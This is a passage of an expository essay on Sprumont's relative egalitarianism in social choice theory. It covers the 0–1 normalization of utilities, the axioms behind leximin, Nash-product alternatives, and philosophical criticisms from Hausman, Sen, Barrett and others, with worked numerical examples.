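Both counterexamples failed when we added an option that everyone found exactly as good as some lottery already available. Sprumont therefore considers a weaker axiom, Independence of Redundant Alternatives, which he adapts from Dhillon and Mertens. It requires the social ranking to stay the same only when every new option is redundant, meaning that everyone finds it exactly as good as the same available lottery. An inessential option may match a different lottery for each person.

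If Ann and Ben have opposite preferences over a and c, their normalized utilities from any lottery over the two add up to 1. An option worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.1 to Ben is redundant because some lottery over a and c gives both people the same utilities. An option f worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben is inessential, since both values lie between 0 and 1, but it is not redundant because no lottery over a and c matches it for both people.

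The weaker axiom is enough for the first lemma, because copies of existing options are redundant, but not for the merging argument in the second, where the options from one problem need not match any lottery in the other. Sprumont's Example 3 illustrates the difference with a rule that first finds the list of normalized utilities with the highest product among all those that acceptable lotteries can produce. The rule then raises each person's normalized utility to the power of that person's entry in the list and applies leximin. Redundant options add no new lists, so they cannot change the exponents, whereas inessential options can.

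With only a and c acceptable, the product is highest when Ann and Ben each get 0.5, so their exponents are equal and a coin toss is best. Adding f moves the highest product to 0.9 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben, and these become their exponents. The toss now gives Ann 0.5 to the power 0.9, about 0.54, and Ben the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. A lottery over a and c with a 0.6 chance of a gives them both about 0.63, so it ranks above the toss.

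For two people, this rule satisfies the other four axioms. Separability adds almost nothing to the Pareto principle here, because if one person is indifferent between two options, the other person's preference already decides how they are ranked. So the weaker axiom cannot replace the stronger one when there are only two people.

Suppose Dora joins Ann and Ben, with a, c and f acceptable. If she is indifferent among all the options, the exponents for Ann and Ben are still 0.9 and 0.5, and the lottery with a 0.6 chance of a beats the coin toss between a and c. If she instead finds a and c equally good and f worse, the coin toss has the highest product. Ann and Ben then have equal exponents, and the toss wins. Dora is indifferent between the two lotteries in both cases, yet her preferences change how the rule ranks them, so the rule violates separability.

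Sprumont left open whether the weaker axiom suffices for three or more people, and said the question seemed difficult. No answer appears to have been published. Peitler and Schlag adapted Example 3 to weighted sums, with weights that depend on where a similar product is highest. Their version shows that a redundancy axiom is too weak to replace their own independence axiom for any number of people. But they impose neither separability nor Sprumont's compromise axiom, so their result does not settle his question.

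There is some reason to hope for a positive answer, since Dhillon and Mertens obtain the 0–1 scale from redundancy and several other axioms, one of which resembles separability. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) extends the approach to people who disagree about probabilities, combining a redundancy condition with one on how the group's preferences respond to those of its members. However, these results require society itself to maximize expected utility, which excludes leximin, so a proof for relative egalitarianism would have to do without that requirement.

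### Convenience as the justification

Sprumont does not think there are compelling ethical reasons for Independence of Inessential Expansions. He defends it, as he would defend Arrow's condition and other independence axioms, mainly because it is convenient in practice. Society needs to reconsider its ranking only when a new option changes somebody's best or worst outcome. He concedes that singling out these changes is "definitely somewhat ad hoc", but finds it natural and hard to avoid. Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining theory contains a similar restriction.

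Peitler and Schlag chose their version for a different reason: to stay as close to Arrow's conditions as possible without running into his impossibility result. This argument helps Sprumont less, because Peitler and Schlag also require society to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and a stronger independence condition is available without that requirement.

Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, studies such a condition for people who may disagree about probabilities. Independence of Harmless Expansions requires the social ranking of existing options to stay the same when a new option is added that nobody finds worse than their current worst, even if it is better than their current best. Together with a weak Pareto principle and a continuity condition, it leads to ranking options by the product of people's utilities, each measured from that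 person's worst outcome. People may have different weights in the product, but the weights can depend only on their beliefs about probabilities.

His example concerns research into two diseases. One person has disease A and another has disease B, and each values no treatment at 0, a good treatment at ½ and an excellent one at 1. On the 0–1 scale, a good treatment for A alone ties with a good treatment for B alone, whether we use the sum or leximin. If an excellent treatment for B turns out to be impossible, a good one becomes the second person's best outcome and counts as 1. Both rules then rank treating B higher. To choose between two good treatments, society has to know whether an excellent one is possible, which may be very hard to find out. Ranking by the product of utilities avoids the problem, because doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every option and leaves the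 ranking unchanged.

The product is more convenient because it requires us to identify only each person's worst outcome, but it conflicts with the value that relative egalitarianism places on compromise. The lists (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) each have a product of 0.1, while (0.2, 0.2), which lies between them for both people, has a product of 0.04 and so ranks below both.

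## What the 0–1 scale measures and where it misleads

Relative egalitarianism gives priority to the person with the lowest normalized utility. That person is the worst off only if people with equal normalized utilities are equally well off. Sprumont describes his axioms as selecting 0–1 utilities as "the adequate measure of individual welfare". But the axiom that selects them is Independence of Inessential Expansions, which he defends mainly as convenient, so the claim that they measure welfare needs a separate argument.

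Adding normalized utilities requires only that the distance from worst to best outcome matter equally for everyone. Leximin also requires that everyone's worst outcome be equally bad.

### Is everyone equally well off at their best?

Suppose the only acceptable options are to give a dollar to a rich person or to a poor one. Each person has a normalized utility of 1 with the dollar and 0 without it, so the two options rank equally. Fleurbaey and Zuber recall that Luce and Raiffa used small gambles of this kind to criticize the scale.

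The kindergarten example is more disturbing. Option x gives four children one extra toy each, and option y cures a fifth child of a fatal illness. If these are the only acceptable options, each child has utility 1 under the option that benefits them and 0 under the other. Both options leave somebody at 0, but x leaves fewer children there, so leximin ranks x above y. The best lottery under the rule is a fair coin toss between them. An advocate of the rule would have to reply that letting a child die for four toys is not an acceptable option.

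Sen doubted that the two ends of the range are the right points to equate. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he considered another method, which sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and makes their utilities from all the options add up to 1. He thought neither method was noticeably fairer, although they can rank social options differently. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, a coin toss between a and c ranks above b on the 0–1 scale. On the other scale, b ranks higher because the lowest utility under b is Ben's 4/14, or 0.286, while the lowest under the toss is Ana's 50/180, or 0.278.

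According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, some advocates of the 0–1 scale, including Isbell and Segal, reply that fairness requires society to treat everyone's best outcome as equivalent, and likewise everyone's worst. They do not claim that people are equally well off at their best. This position is coherent, but it weakens the case for leximin. The usual reason for helping the worst-off first is that their lives are going badly, but a rich person who misses out on a dollar is not badly off.

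### Hausman's argument from preference satisfaction

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the 0–1 scale without appealing to fairness, then used it to argue against a theory of welfare. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman 1995) considers the theory that a person's welfare is the extent to which the world matches their preferences, whatever they feel about it. On this theory, utility only indicates where an outcome stands in a person's ranking.

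If all we know is the order in which two people rank outcomes, we can compare their positions only at the top and the bottom. Counting the outcomes above and below each person's position doesn't help, because the count depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, and with lotteries there are infinitely many on both sides. The count would also depend on what each person happens to be able to imagine, which Hausman considers morally irrelevant.

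Preferences over lotteries add information about the distances between options in a person's ranking. This doesn't help us compare people's utilities if someone's utility lacks an upper or lower limit, because the distance to the missing end is then infinite. If everyone's utility has both limits, Hausman argues that the only correct comparison gives the top of each person's ranking 1 and the bottom 0.

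Suppose that Jill and Ira are both at the bottom of their preference rankings, and someone claims that Jill is worse off. Neither has any preference satisfaction, so Jill cannot be worse off unless welfare includes something besides preference satisfaction. Hausman adds a second argument. Suppose Jill's preferences become identical to Ira's while she stays at the bottom. She is now level with Ira, whose welfare has not changed, so if she was worse off than him before, her welfare must have risen. But it must also have stayed the same, because her preferences are still wholly unsatisfied.

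The resulting comparisons are hard to accept. If someone can imagine great bliss, the top of their range is higher, so any ordinary outcome lies lower in it and they count as worse off than someone with less imagination. Being able to imagine great misery makes a person count as better off. Hausman accepts that intuitions like these, and the objections of Sen, Rawls and others, count against the scale as a measure of welfare. Since he thinks the preference-satisfaction view leads to the scale, he concludes that we should reject the view.

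Hausman's argument gives relative egalitarianism less support than it might seem to. His scale runs over everything a person has ever conceived of, and he explicitly distinguishes it from one that runs over the feasible options. A person's best acceptable outcome may be near the bottom of their full ranking. On Sprumont's scale, 0.7 means a person gets seven tenths of the most they could gain from this decision, measured from their worst acceptable outcome. Equalizing this share is reasonable when people have equal claims on a decision, but two people with 0.7 may lead very unequal lives.

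Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, argues that Hausman fails to establish the 0–1 scale as the only way to compare preference satisfaction. She also questions his premise that a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people, because the same test could undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. Neither objection supports reading the scale as a measure of welfare. If the first is correct, the preference-satisfaction view of well-being no longer leads to the scale. The second might save that view, but it would not make the scale's comparisons any fairer.

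Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, accepts that a theory based only on choices must treat people at their best outcomes as equally well off. He then imagines reading minds and finding that John is depressed at his best outcome while someone else is happy at theirs. The theory has to treat John's depression as irrelevant. Its defender cannot reply that nobody is depressed at their best outcome, because that is a claim about how choices relate to mental states, and the theory relies on choices to avoid such claims. The objection applies equally to a scale over the acceptable set and to one over all conceivable outcomes.

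Attitudes to risk also affect the scale. Suppose two people are to share $100, and the acceptable options are all the ways of dividing it. Utility is proportional to money for the first person and to the square root of money for the second, who is therefore more averse to risk. With $25 each, the first has a utility of 0.25 and the second 0.5. The risk-averse person counts as better off at every amount between the extremes, so relative egalitarianism gives them only about $38 and the other person $62, which gives both a utility of 0.62. Fleurbaey and Zuber find such comparisons counterintuitive because we tend to regard risk aversion as a burden. They propose a different scale for utilitarians, on which everyone's utility has the same level and the same slope at the poverty line. A more risk-averse person then has lower utility on both sides of the line. Their method needs a poverty line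 and a measure of consumption, neither of which exists in Sprumont's abstract setting.

### How an option that nobody wants changes the choice

Arrow's worry about new options is easiest to see when the new option is plainly inferior. We can add such an option, d, to the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo. It is unrelated to the earlier option d.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, raw utility | 100 | 80 | 0 | 50 |
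| Ben, raw utility | 2 | 6 | 12 | −8 |
| Cleo, raw utility | −1 | −4 | −11 | −6 |
| Ana, normalized | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben, normalized without d | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | |
| Ben, normalized with d | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo, normalized | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three people prefer b to d. Ana's and Cleo's ranges stay the same, but Ben's doubles from 10 to 20 because d is much worse for him than a. His normalized utility from b rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

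Without d, the best lottery was b with probability 10/13 and c with probability 3/13, which gave Ben and Cleo 7/13 each. With d added, the same lottery gives Ben 10/13 and leaves Cleo at 7/13, or 0.54. Choosing b for certain gives both of them 0.7, and no lottery does better. If we weight Ben's utility by 0.65 and Cleo's by 0.35, the total is 0.7 for b, 0.675 for a, 0.65 for c and 0.175 for d, so any lottery that gives some probability to a, c or d leaves Ben or Cleo below 0.7.

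Society therefore switches to b for certain. Ben's expected raw utility falls from 7.4 to 6, while Ana's and Cleo's both rise. Ben loses his chance of c because of an option that nobody wants and society will not choose.

Ignoring every option that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody would not always prevent this. It would remove d, but not a version of d worth 101 to Ana, which is narrowly her favourite and has the same effect on Ben. Ignoring such options also conflicts with the axiom behind the scale. A new option slightly better than c for Ana and Cleo, and equally good for Ben, lies within everyone's existing range, but it would eliminate c and so raise the bottom of Ana's and Cleo's scales.

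### Does valuing compromise justify the reversal?

Sprumont defends menu dependence by arguing that a society cannot value compromise without it. In the earlier example with Ann and Ben, b was one of two extremes until a further option made it a compromise. Peitler and Schlag support menu dependence with an example from Sen, in which a polite guest may leave the last apple in the basket but take one if there are two. The second apple changes what it means to take one, and they suggest that the fairness of a social option can likewise depend on what else is feasible.

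These arguments show that some menu dependence is desirable, but the value of compromise does not explain the reversal caused by d. In Sprumont's sense, an option is a compromise between two others if people disagree about those two and everyone ranks it above the one they like less and no higher than the one they like more. For b to be a compromise between d and another option, at least one person would have to find d at least as good as b, and nobody does. The same is true of a and of the lottery that society abandons, so adding d makes none of them a compromise with d. The reversal comes from the scale, which changes whenever someone's worst outcome changes, even if nobody would argue for that outcome.

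One way to avoid such reversals is to take the best and worst over all possible alternatives instead of only the acceptable ones. Peitler and Schlag give axioms for a utilitarian rule of this kind alongside their menu-dependent one. If d is a possible alternative, Ben's range is 20 whether or not d is acceptable, so the ranking of a, b and c does not change. In the kindergarten example, even leximin ranks y above x once the scale covers outcomes in which one of the other children dies. But preferences over unavailable outcomes now affect the choice. Somebody also has to list all the possible alternatives, and including a remote catastrophe can change the scale as much as d does.

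### Who decides what is acceptable

Ana and Cleo gain if society counts d as acceptable, and Ben gains if it doesn't, so they might fight over its status even if all three agree that nobody should choose it. Suppose d is the closure of Ben's shop without compensation. If the law permits this, Ben's scores under a and b go up while his score under c stays at 1, which weakens his claim to a better outcome. A law that protects his shop strengthens his claim, even if nobody ever meant to close it. The rule therefore requires society to do less for someone when it considers greater harm to that person permissible.

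Sprumont treats defining the acceptable set as a fundamental ethical issue that comes before aggregation. Feasibility is largely a matter of fact, but his second requirement, that options be ethically acceptable, leaves room for choice. Peitler and Schlag raise a similar concern about his 2019 theory, in which the scale depends on a separately specified set of relevant outcomes. They argue that, without further restrictions, a planner could justify nearly any decision by choosing that set to suit it. The danger is smaller when the set must consist of options that society could actually adopt, but the example of d shows that a single disputed option can still change the result. A group using the rule would be wise to settle what is acceptable before anyone knows whose utility range a disputed option would widen.

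### One extreme outcome can dominate the scale

If d is far worse for Ben, with a raw utility of −998 instead of −8, his normalized utilities from a, b and c become 0.990, 0.994 and 1. On this scale he is almost perfectly satisfied with any of them, so the choice depends almost entirely on Ana and Cleo. The best lottery selects a, Ben's worst option before d was added, with probability 0.97 and b with probability 0.03. His expected raw utility falls to 2.1, compared with 7.4 without d and 6 with the milder version of d. A mistake in measuring how bad d is for him would have the same effect.

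An extremely good outcome has the opposite effect. If one acceptable outcome would be far better for Ana than the others, the others all give her a low score, and the rule treats her as badly off until she gets a good chance of something better.

In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend a scale that uses every option. They argue that to give people, or rival moral theories, an equal say, we should give their utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. One outlier among many options then matters less than it does on the 0–1 scale. Adding the extreme version of d to a thousand options spread out like a, b and c would multiply Ben's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by about 8, but his range by 101. Adding it to only a, b and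 c would multiply his standard deviation by 106, so the method offers no protection against outliers when there are few options. The variance also changes when we add copies of an option, so a ranking based on it depends on how finely we divide the options and violates even the weaker independence axiom, which concerns only redundant alternatives.

### Relative Nash welfarism: when the best outcome is hard to identify

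Sometimes there is no best outcome to put at 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if income has no upper limit and people always want more, nobody has a maximum utility. Even where a maximum exists, it may depend on facts that society doesn't yet know, such as how much of some good will be available to distribute. The worst outcome is often clearer, since it may be to receive nothing.

For such cases, Sprumont (2017), in *Relative Nash Welfarism*, proposes ranking lotteries by the product of everyone's utilities, each measured from that person's worst outcome. This is the simple form of his later rule for people with different beliefs, with everyone agreeing on the probabilities and all utilities weighted equally. Only this rule satisfies anonymity, the Weak Pareto Principle and Independence of Harmless Expansions. The Weak Pareto Principle requires society to share any strict preference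 that everyone holds, and to be indifferent when everyone is. Independence of Harmless Expansions allows new outcomes to change the ranking of the existing lotteries only if one of them is worse for somebody than every existing outcome.

For two people the proof is short. Independence of Harmless Expansions lets us merge two problems as in the previous section, but now only the worst outcomes have to match. Society can therefore use only utilities measured from each person's worst outcome, and multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number never changes the ranking. By anonymity, the lists (v, 1) and (1, v) tie. Multiplying the second person's utilities by w shows that (v, w) ties with (1, vw), so any two lists with the same product tie. A list with product P then ties with (√P, √P), and the Pareto principle ranks these equal lists higher when P is larger.

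Measured from each person's worst outcome, b gives Ana, Ben and Cleo utilities of 80, 4 and 7, with a product of 2,240. Options a and c each leave somebody at 0, so they tie with products of 0, although leximin ranks a higher. A coin toss between a and c has a product of 50 × 5 × 5, or 1,250. The product rule therefore ranks b above the toss and every other lottery. It still does when we add the earlier option e, which was worth 200 to Ana and as bad as possible for Ben and Cleo, whereas under relative egalitarianism adding e reversed the ranking of b and the toss.

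The rule gives no such protection at the bottom of the range. When the milder version of d becomes acceptable, Ben's utilities from a and b rise from 0 and 4 to 10 and 14. The product for a is now 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000, against 80 × 14 × 7 = 7,840 for b, so the rule selects a instead of b. This leaves Ben worse off than relative egalitarianism would, since it selects b in the same situation.

If the worst outcomes are the uncertain ones, we can measure how far each person falls short of their best outcome instead of how far they rise above their worst. The corresponding axiom says that the ranking doesn't change when we add options that nobody finds better than their current best. Under the resulting rule, an option ranks higher when the product of people's shortfalls is smaller. If two people have opposite preferences over a and b, each option gives one of them a shortfall of 0, so both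 products are 0. A fair coin toss between a and b gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it ranks below both, whereas Diamond wanted it to rank above them.

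## How a preference for compromise leads to leximin

The inessential-expansion axiom requires society to use normalized utilities, and Sprumont's other axioms determine how to aggregate them. He proves that relative egalitarianism is the only aggregation rule that satisfies all five of the following conditions.

- Pareto Principle: if everyone finds a at least as good as b, so does society. If somebody also strictly prefers a, so does society.
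- Anonymity: swapping preferences between people does not change the social ranking.
- Preference for Compromise: suppose some people prefer a to b and all the others prefer b to a. If everyone finds c better than whichever of the two they like less, and no better than the one they like more, then society must rank c at least as high as a or at least as high as b.
- Independence of Inessential Expansions: new options that change nobody's best or worst outcome do not change the ranking of the existing lotteries.
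- Separability: if some people are indifferent between a and b, the social ranking of a and b does not depend on what else those people prefer.

None of these conditions mentions utility or the worst-off person. Preference for Compromise depends on where c stands in each person's own ranking, not on whether one person is better off than another. Leximin's comparisons between people appear only when the axioms are combined.

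Relative egalitarianism satisfies Preference for Compromise because the person with the lowest normalized utility under c likes either a or b less than c. That option therefore has a lower minimum than c, and leximin ranks it below c.

### How poor a compromise can be

Suppose option a gives two people normalized utilities of (1, 0), option b gives them (0, 1), and option c gives them (0.01, 0.01). Each person slightly prefers c to their worst outcome, so c counts as a compromise, and society must rank it at least as high as the worse of a and b. Anonymity and neutrality make a and b tie, so c must be at least as good as both.

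In fact c must be strictly better than a and b. We can add an option worth (0.005, 0.005). It is also a compromise, so it is at least as good as a and b, and c is better than it by the Pareto Principle. Sprumont thinks society should always strictly prefer a compromise to at least one of the extremes, but he doesn't need to assume this because it follows from the weaker version and the other axioms.

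Moving from a to c lowers the first person's utility by 0.99 and raises the second's by 0.01. Sprumont calls the axiom very powerful and acknowledges that it favours even the poorest compromises.

The axiom goes far beyond Diamond's point about the coin toss. Suppose we required only that a lottery between a and b be at least as good as the worse of the two. Relative utilitarianism would pass, because the lottery's total utility lies between the totals for a and b. Ranking by the product of normalized utilities would also pass. For example, a fair toss between (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) gives both people 0.55, which raises the product from 0.1 to about 0.3. Both rules fail the full axiom because it also covers compromises that are not lotteries between the extremes. The sum is 0.02 for c and 1 for each extreme, and the product, as we saw earlier, can also rank a compromise below both extremes.

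Such verdicts matter even though a society that can toss a coin between a and b will never choose c. The proof uses poor compromises as intermediate steps, and the rankings it reaches also cover options that the society might well choose.

### From compromise to maximin

Independence of Inessential Expansions, the Pareto Principle and Separability together imply that society ranks all lists of normalized utilities by a single ordering. The rest of the proof shows that this ordering is leximin.

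The list (0.2, 0.9) has a higher sum than (0.3, 0.4), 1.1 against 0.7. Anonymity implies that (0.2, 0.9) ties with its mirror image, (0.9, 0.2). Each person has utility 0.2 in one of these two lists and 0.9 in the other. Both 0.3 and 0.4 lie between those values, so (0.3, 0.4) is a compromise between the two lists. It must rank at least as high as one of them, and because they tie, at least as high as both.

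We can show that (0.3, 0.4) ranks strictly higher than (0.2, 0.9) by repeating the argument with (0.21, 0.91) and its mirror image. The list (0.3, 0.4) is still a compromise between these two, so it is at least as good as (0.21, 0.91), which is better than (0.2, 0.9) by the Pareto Principle.

With three people, one rearrangement is no longer enough. Suppose we are ranking (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) against (0.2, 0.6, 0.9). Rotating the entries of the second option gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), but (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) isn't a compromise between the second option and this rotation, because the third person has at least 0.6 in both. We therefore also use the remaining rotation, (0.6, 0.9, 0.2), and proceed in two steps. All three rotations tie by Anonymity.

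1. The list (0.25, 0.25, 0.65) is a compromise between (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2, 0.6). It is therefore at least as good as the rotations.
2. The list (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) is a compromise between (0.25, 0.25, 0.65) and (0.6, 0.9, 0.2). It is therefore at least as good as one of them, and in either case at least as good as the rotations.

As before, starting from slightly better rotations makes the preference strict. So society accepts losses of 0.3 and 0.6 for two people in return for a gain of 0.1 for the person who had the least.

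Sprumont extends the argument to any number of people by introducing one rearrangement of the list at a time. He uses every possible order and adds a slightly different small amount to each, so that nobody has the same utility in any two of the resulting lists. It follows that society must prefer a list with a higher minimum to one with a lower minimum. This is relative maximin, except that the argument does not yet establish how to rank lists with equal minimums.

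The intermediate list (0.25, 0.25, 0.65) need not match any available option. Since it lies within everyone's range, we can add an option with those utilities without changing how the others are ranked. We can do this because Sprumont allows people to have any von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. In a narrower setting, such as dividing goods among people who care only about their own share, the options the proof needs may not exist. Sprumont believes a version of the theorem holds there too, but says that finding it is not straightforward.

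### Separability and the second worst-off

Under maximin, (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4, 1) tie because both have a minimum of 0.2. But the first person is indifferent between the two options, so by Separability we can replace that person's preferences with others under which both options are their best, without changing how society ranks the two. The lists become (1, 0.5, 0.6) and (1, 0.4, 1). The minimums are now 0.5 and 0.4, so society prefers the first option, both before and after the replacement.

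If the second-lowest utilities are also equal, we raise those to 1 as well and compare the third-lowest, and so on. When the equal utilities belong to different people, Anonymity lets us sort both lists first. The resulting ranking is leximin, in which two lists tie if they are identical after sorting.

Sprumont's published proof also uses Separability earlier, to deal with people who are indifferent between all the options. The working paper *Relative Egalitarianism and Related Criteria* (Sprumont, 2009) gives a longer argument, without Separability, that the other four axioms imply that the option with the higher minimum utility ranks higher. For two people, those four axioms also imply Separability, because when the lower utilities are equal, the Pareto Principle decides between the higher ones. Separability is therefore needed only when there are three or more people and the minimums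 tie.

A weaker condition is enough even then. Suppose society would prefer a to b if Dora were indifferent between all the options. Then society must still prefer a to b if Dora is indifferent between those two but has preferences about other options.

Some egalitarians would reject Separability. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, points out that the philosophers John Broome and Peter Vallentyne think a condition of this kind separates prioritarians from egalitarians. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, however well off other people are. They can therefore choose between (3, 6, 15, 15) and (1, 10, 15, 15) without considering the two people at 15. An egalitarian who objects to gaps between people may want to know how far the first two are from everyone else. Tungodden (2003), in *The Value of Equality*, argues that egalitarians can accept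 the condition. Those who reject it but accept the other four axioms must prefer the option with the higher minimum normalized utility whenever the minimums differ, but they can break ties differently from leximin.

### Dropping one axiom at a time

None of the five axioms is redundant. For each of them, Sprumont gives a rule that violates it and satisfies the other four.

| Axiom violated | Rule that satisfies the other four |
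|---|---|
| Pareto Principle | Society is indifferent between all options |
| Anonymity | Society adopts the first person's preferences, breaks ties by the second person's, and so on |
| Preference for Compromise | Relative utilitarianism |
| Independence of Inessential Expansions | Leximin applied to other measures of utility, such as the share of acceptable lotteries a person finds no better |
| Separability | Relative maximin, with ties broken by the sum of normalized utilities |

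The two lists from the proof show how the last rule violates Separability. Since (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4, 1) have the same minimum, the rule compares their sums, 1.3 and 1.6, and ranks the second higher. If the first person's utility is 1 under both options instead of 0.2, the minimums are 0.5 and 0.4, so the rule ranks the first higher. The ranking therefore depends on the preferences of someone who is indifferent between the two options.

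Total indifference satisfies Preference for Compromise only because the axiom requires compromises to rank "at least as high", not strictly higher. Sprumont also looked for a rule that violates the Pareto Principle but ranks compromises strictly higher. He proposed upside-down leximin, which applies leximin to how far each person's utility falls short of 1. But this rule violates Preference for Compromise under his definition, which counts (1, 1), the best outcome for both people, as a compromise between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Upside-down leximin ranks (1, 1) below both. The example works if a compromise must be strictly worse for each person than the option they prefer. The theorem is unaffected, because total indifference already shows that the Pareto Principle is needed.

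### Compromise is not the same as equality

Older proofs of leximin begin with utilities that are already comparable between people. Peter Hammond's 1976 proof relies on a condition, now called Hammond Equity, that anyone who doubts leximin will also doubt. If two options differ only for two people, and one of them is worse off than the other under both options, then the option that is better for the worse-off person must be at least as good for society, however much the other person loses. For example, (1, 5, 6) must rank at least as high as (1, 4, 10), although one person loses 4 so that another can gain 1.

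In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed that a different set of conditions leaves only three kinds of ranking: leximin, its opposite, which puts the best-off person first, and rankings that follow the sum of utilities whenever two sums differ. A mild equity condition rules out the opposite of leximin, but as Barrett notes, their proof gives no basis for choosing between leximin and the sum. In Sprumont's theorem, Preference for Compromise rules out the sum.

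The compromise axiom looks milder than Hammond Equity because it never mentions the worse-off, and most people like compromises. But people usually have in mind compromises that give each side a reasonable part of what it wants. An opponent of leximin can accept those and still reject (0.01, 0.01), where each side gets a utility of only 0.01. The theorem shows how much follows from the axiom, but it gives no independent reason to accept the axiom in such extreme cases.

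The axioms also don't show that leximin promotes equality. Barrett compares (1.99, 2.01, 2.01, 2.01, 2.01) with (2, 2, 100, 1000, 10000). The first is almost perfectly equal, but maximin ranks the second higher because its minimum is higher by 0.01. He then shows that such cases arise on any reasonable conception of equality. One example starts from (9, 15, 15). Moving 8 units from the first person to the third gives (1, 15, 23), and moving 14 from the second to the third gives (1, 1, 37). Both transfers reduce equality because they take from someone worse off and give to someone better off. Adding 13 to everyone's total gives (14, 14, 50) and doesn't change the gaps between people. So if we measure equality by those gaps, (9, 15, 15) is more equal than (14, 14, 50), even though its minimum is lower. A similar argument works for ratios.

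Some proofs derive maximin from the premise that, when efficiency doesn't decide between two distributions, the more equal one is more just. Barrett points out that this premise contradicts maximin in cases like these. His criticism doesn't apply to Sprumont's theorem, because none of Sprumont's axioms ranks distributions by how equal they are. But Sprumont's rule also ranks (0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1) above (0.19, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21). Despite its name, relative egalitarianism gives priority to the lowest normalized utility, even when raising it widens the gaps between people.

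### One person against ninety-nine

Suppose that 99 people have Cleo's preferences and one has Ben's. The normalized utilities from a, b and c are 1, 0.7 and 0 for each of the 99, and 0, 0.4 and 1 for Ben. The best lottery is the same as before: b with probability 10/13 and c with probability 3/13. It gives everyone an expected utility of 7/13, or about 0.54. The best lottery would still be the same with a million people like Cleo.

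Compared with choosing b for certain, the lottery raises Ben's utility by 0.14 and lowers the others' total utility by about 16. Option a would give 99 people everything they want from the decision, but the rule ranks it below both b and the lottery because a leaves Ben at 0.

*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) describes the same pattern in groups that must jointly answer logically connected yes-or-no questions. When two people disagree, an egalitarian procedure selects a compromise that stays the same even if more people join one side. A majoritarian procedure would adopt the larger side's position.

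The size of losses also does not matter under leximin. Raising Ben from 0.40 to 0.41 would justify lowering each of the 99 from 1 to 0.42. Preference for Compromise already contains both features. It divides people into those who prefer a and those who prefer b, but does not depend on how many are on each side or how much anyone gains or loses by moving to c.

Numbers do matter when the minimums tie: the rule ranks a above c because a leaves one person at 0 instead of 99.

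Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, state a very weak condition that leximin violates: imposing a loss on one person and giving gains to everyone else is an improvement if the loss is small enough and the gains are large enough. Under leximin, no such change is an improvement if it lowers the minimum, however small the loss to the worst-off person. They assume that both leximin and utilitarianism are implausible. Nebel and Stefansson, in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, likewise treat the two as opposite extremes.

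### The egalitarian reply

An egalitarian can answer that it is surprisingly hard to stop short of leximin. The argument starts from a case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which an accident in a television station's transmitter room has left Jones trapped and receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, no matter how many millions are watching. On this view, no number of small losses to the well-off outweighs a great benefit to someone who is badly off.

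Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) that Scanlon's judgement, together with replication invariance and standard conditions, implies maximin. Replication invariance requires that copying everyone the same number of times does not change how two distributions rank. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, proves a similar result for leximin using a stronger principle. Under this principle, for any gain to one person, there is some loss so small that it cannot outweigh the gain however many people bear it, as long as they remain better off than the person who gains.

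The lists (0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9) illustrate the argument. We assume that a loss of 0.01 each, for any number of people, never outweighs a gain of 0.09 for somebody who remains worse off than they are. In 55 copies of (0.2, 0.9), 55 people have 0.2 and 55 have 0.9. By this assumption, raising one of the poorer people to 0.29 and taking 0.01 from each of the richer ones doesn't make things worse. After we do this for all 55 poorer people, they have 0.29 each and the richer ones have 0.35 each.

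But everybody would be better off with 55 copies of (0.3, 0.4) than with that. So 55 copies of (0.3, 0.4) must be better than 55 copies of (0.2, 0.9), and by replication invariance (0.3, 0.4) is better than (0.2, 0.9), the same ranking that Preference for Compromise gave. Sakamoto proves that, for a fixed number of people, leximin is the only ranking that satisfies his principle, anonymity, the Pareto principle and replication invariance.

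The argument fails without replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate this with a weighted sum that gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on down to the worst-off. A gain for the worst-off person outweighs losses of the same size for everyone else, but other people's gains can still outweigh a small enough loss for that person. The rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15. If we duplicate everyone, it ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66.

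Fleurbaey and colleagues find such reversals hard to accept and regard replication invariance as highly plausible. Sakamoto is willing to give it up. His proposal combines average well-being with a penalty for shortfalls below a poverty threshold, and the weight of the penalty depends on the size of the population. The egalitarian reply therefore shows that rejecting leximin has a drawback, but some people who have studied the drawback accept it.

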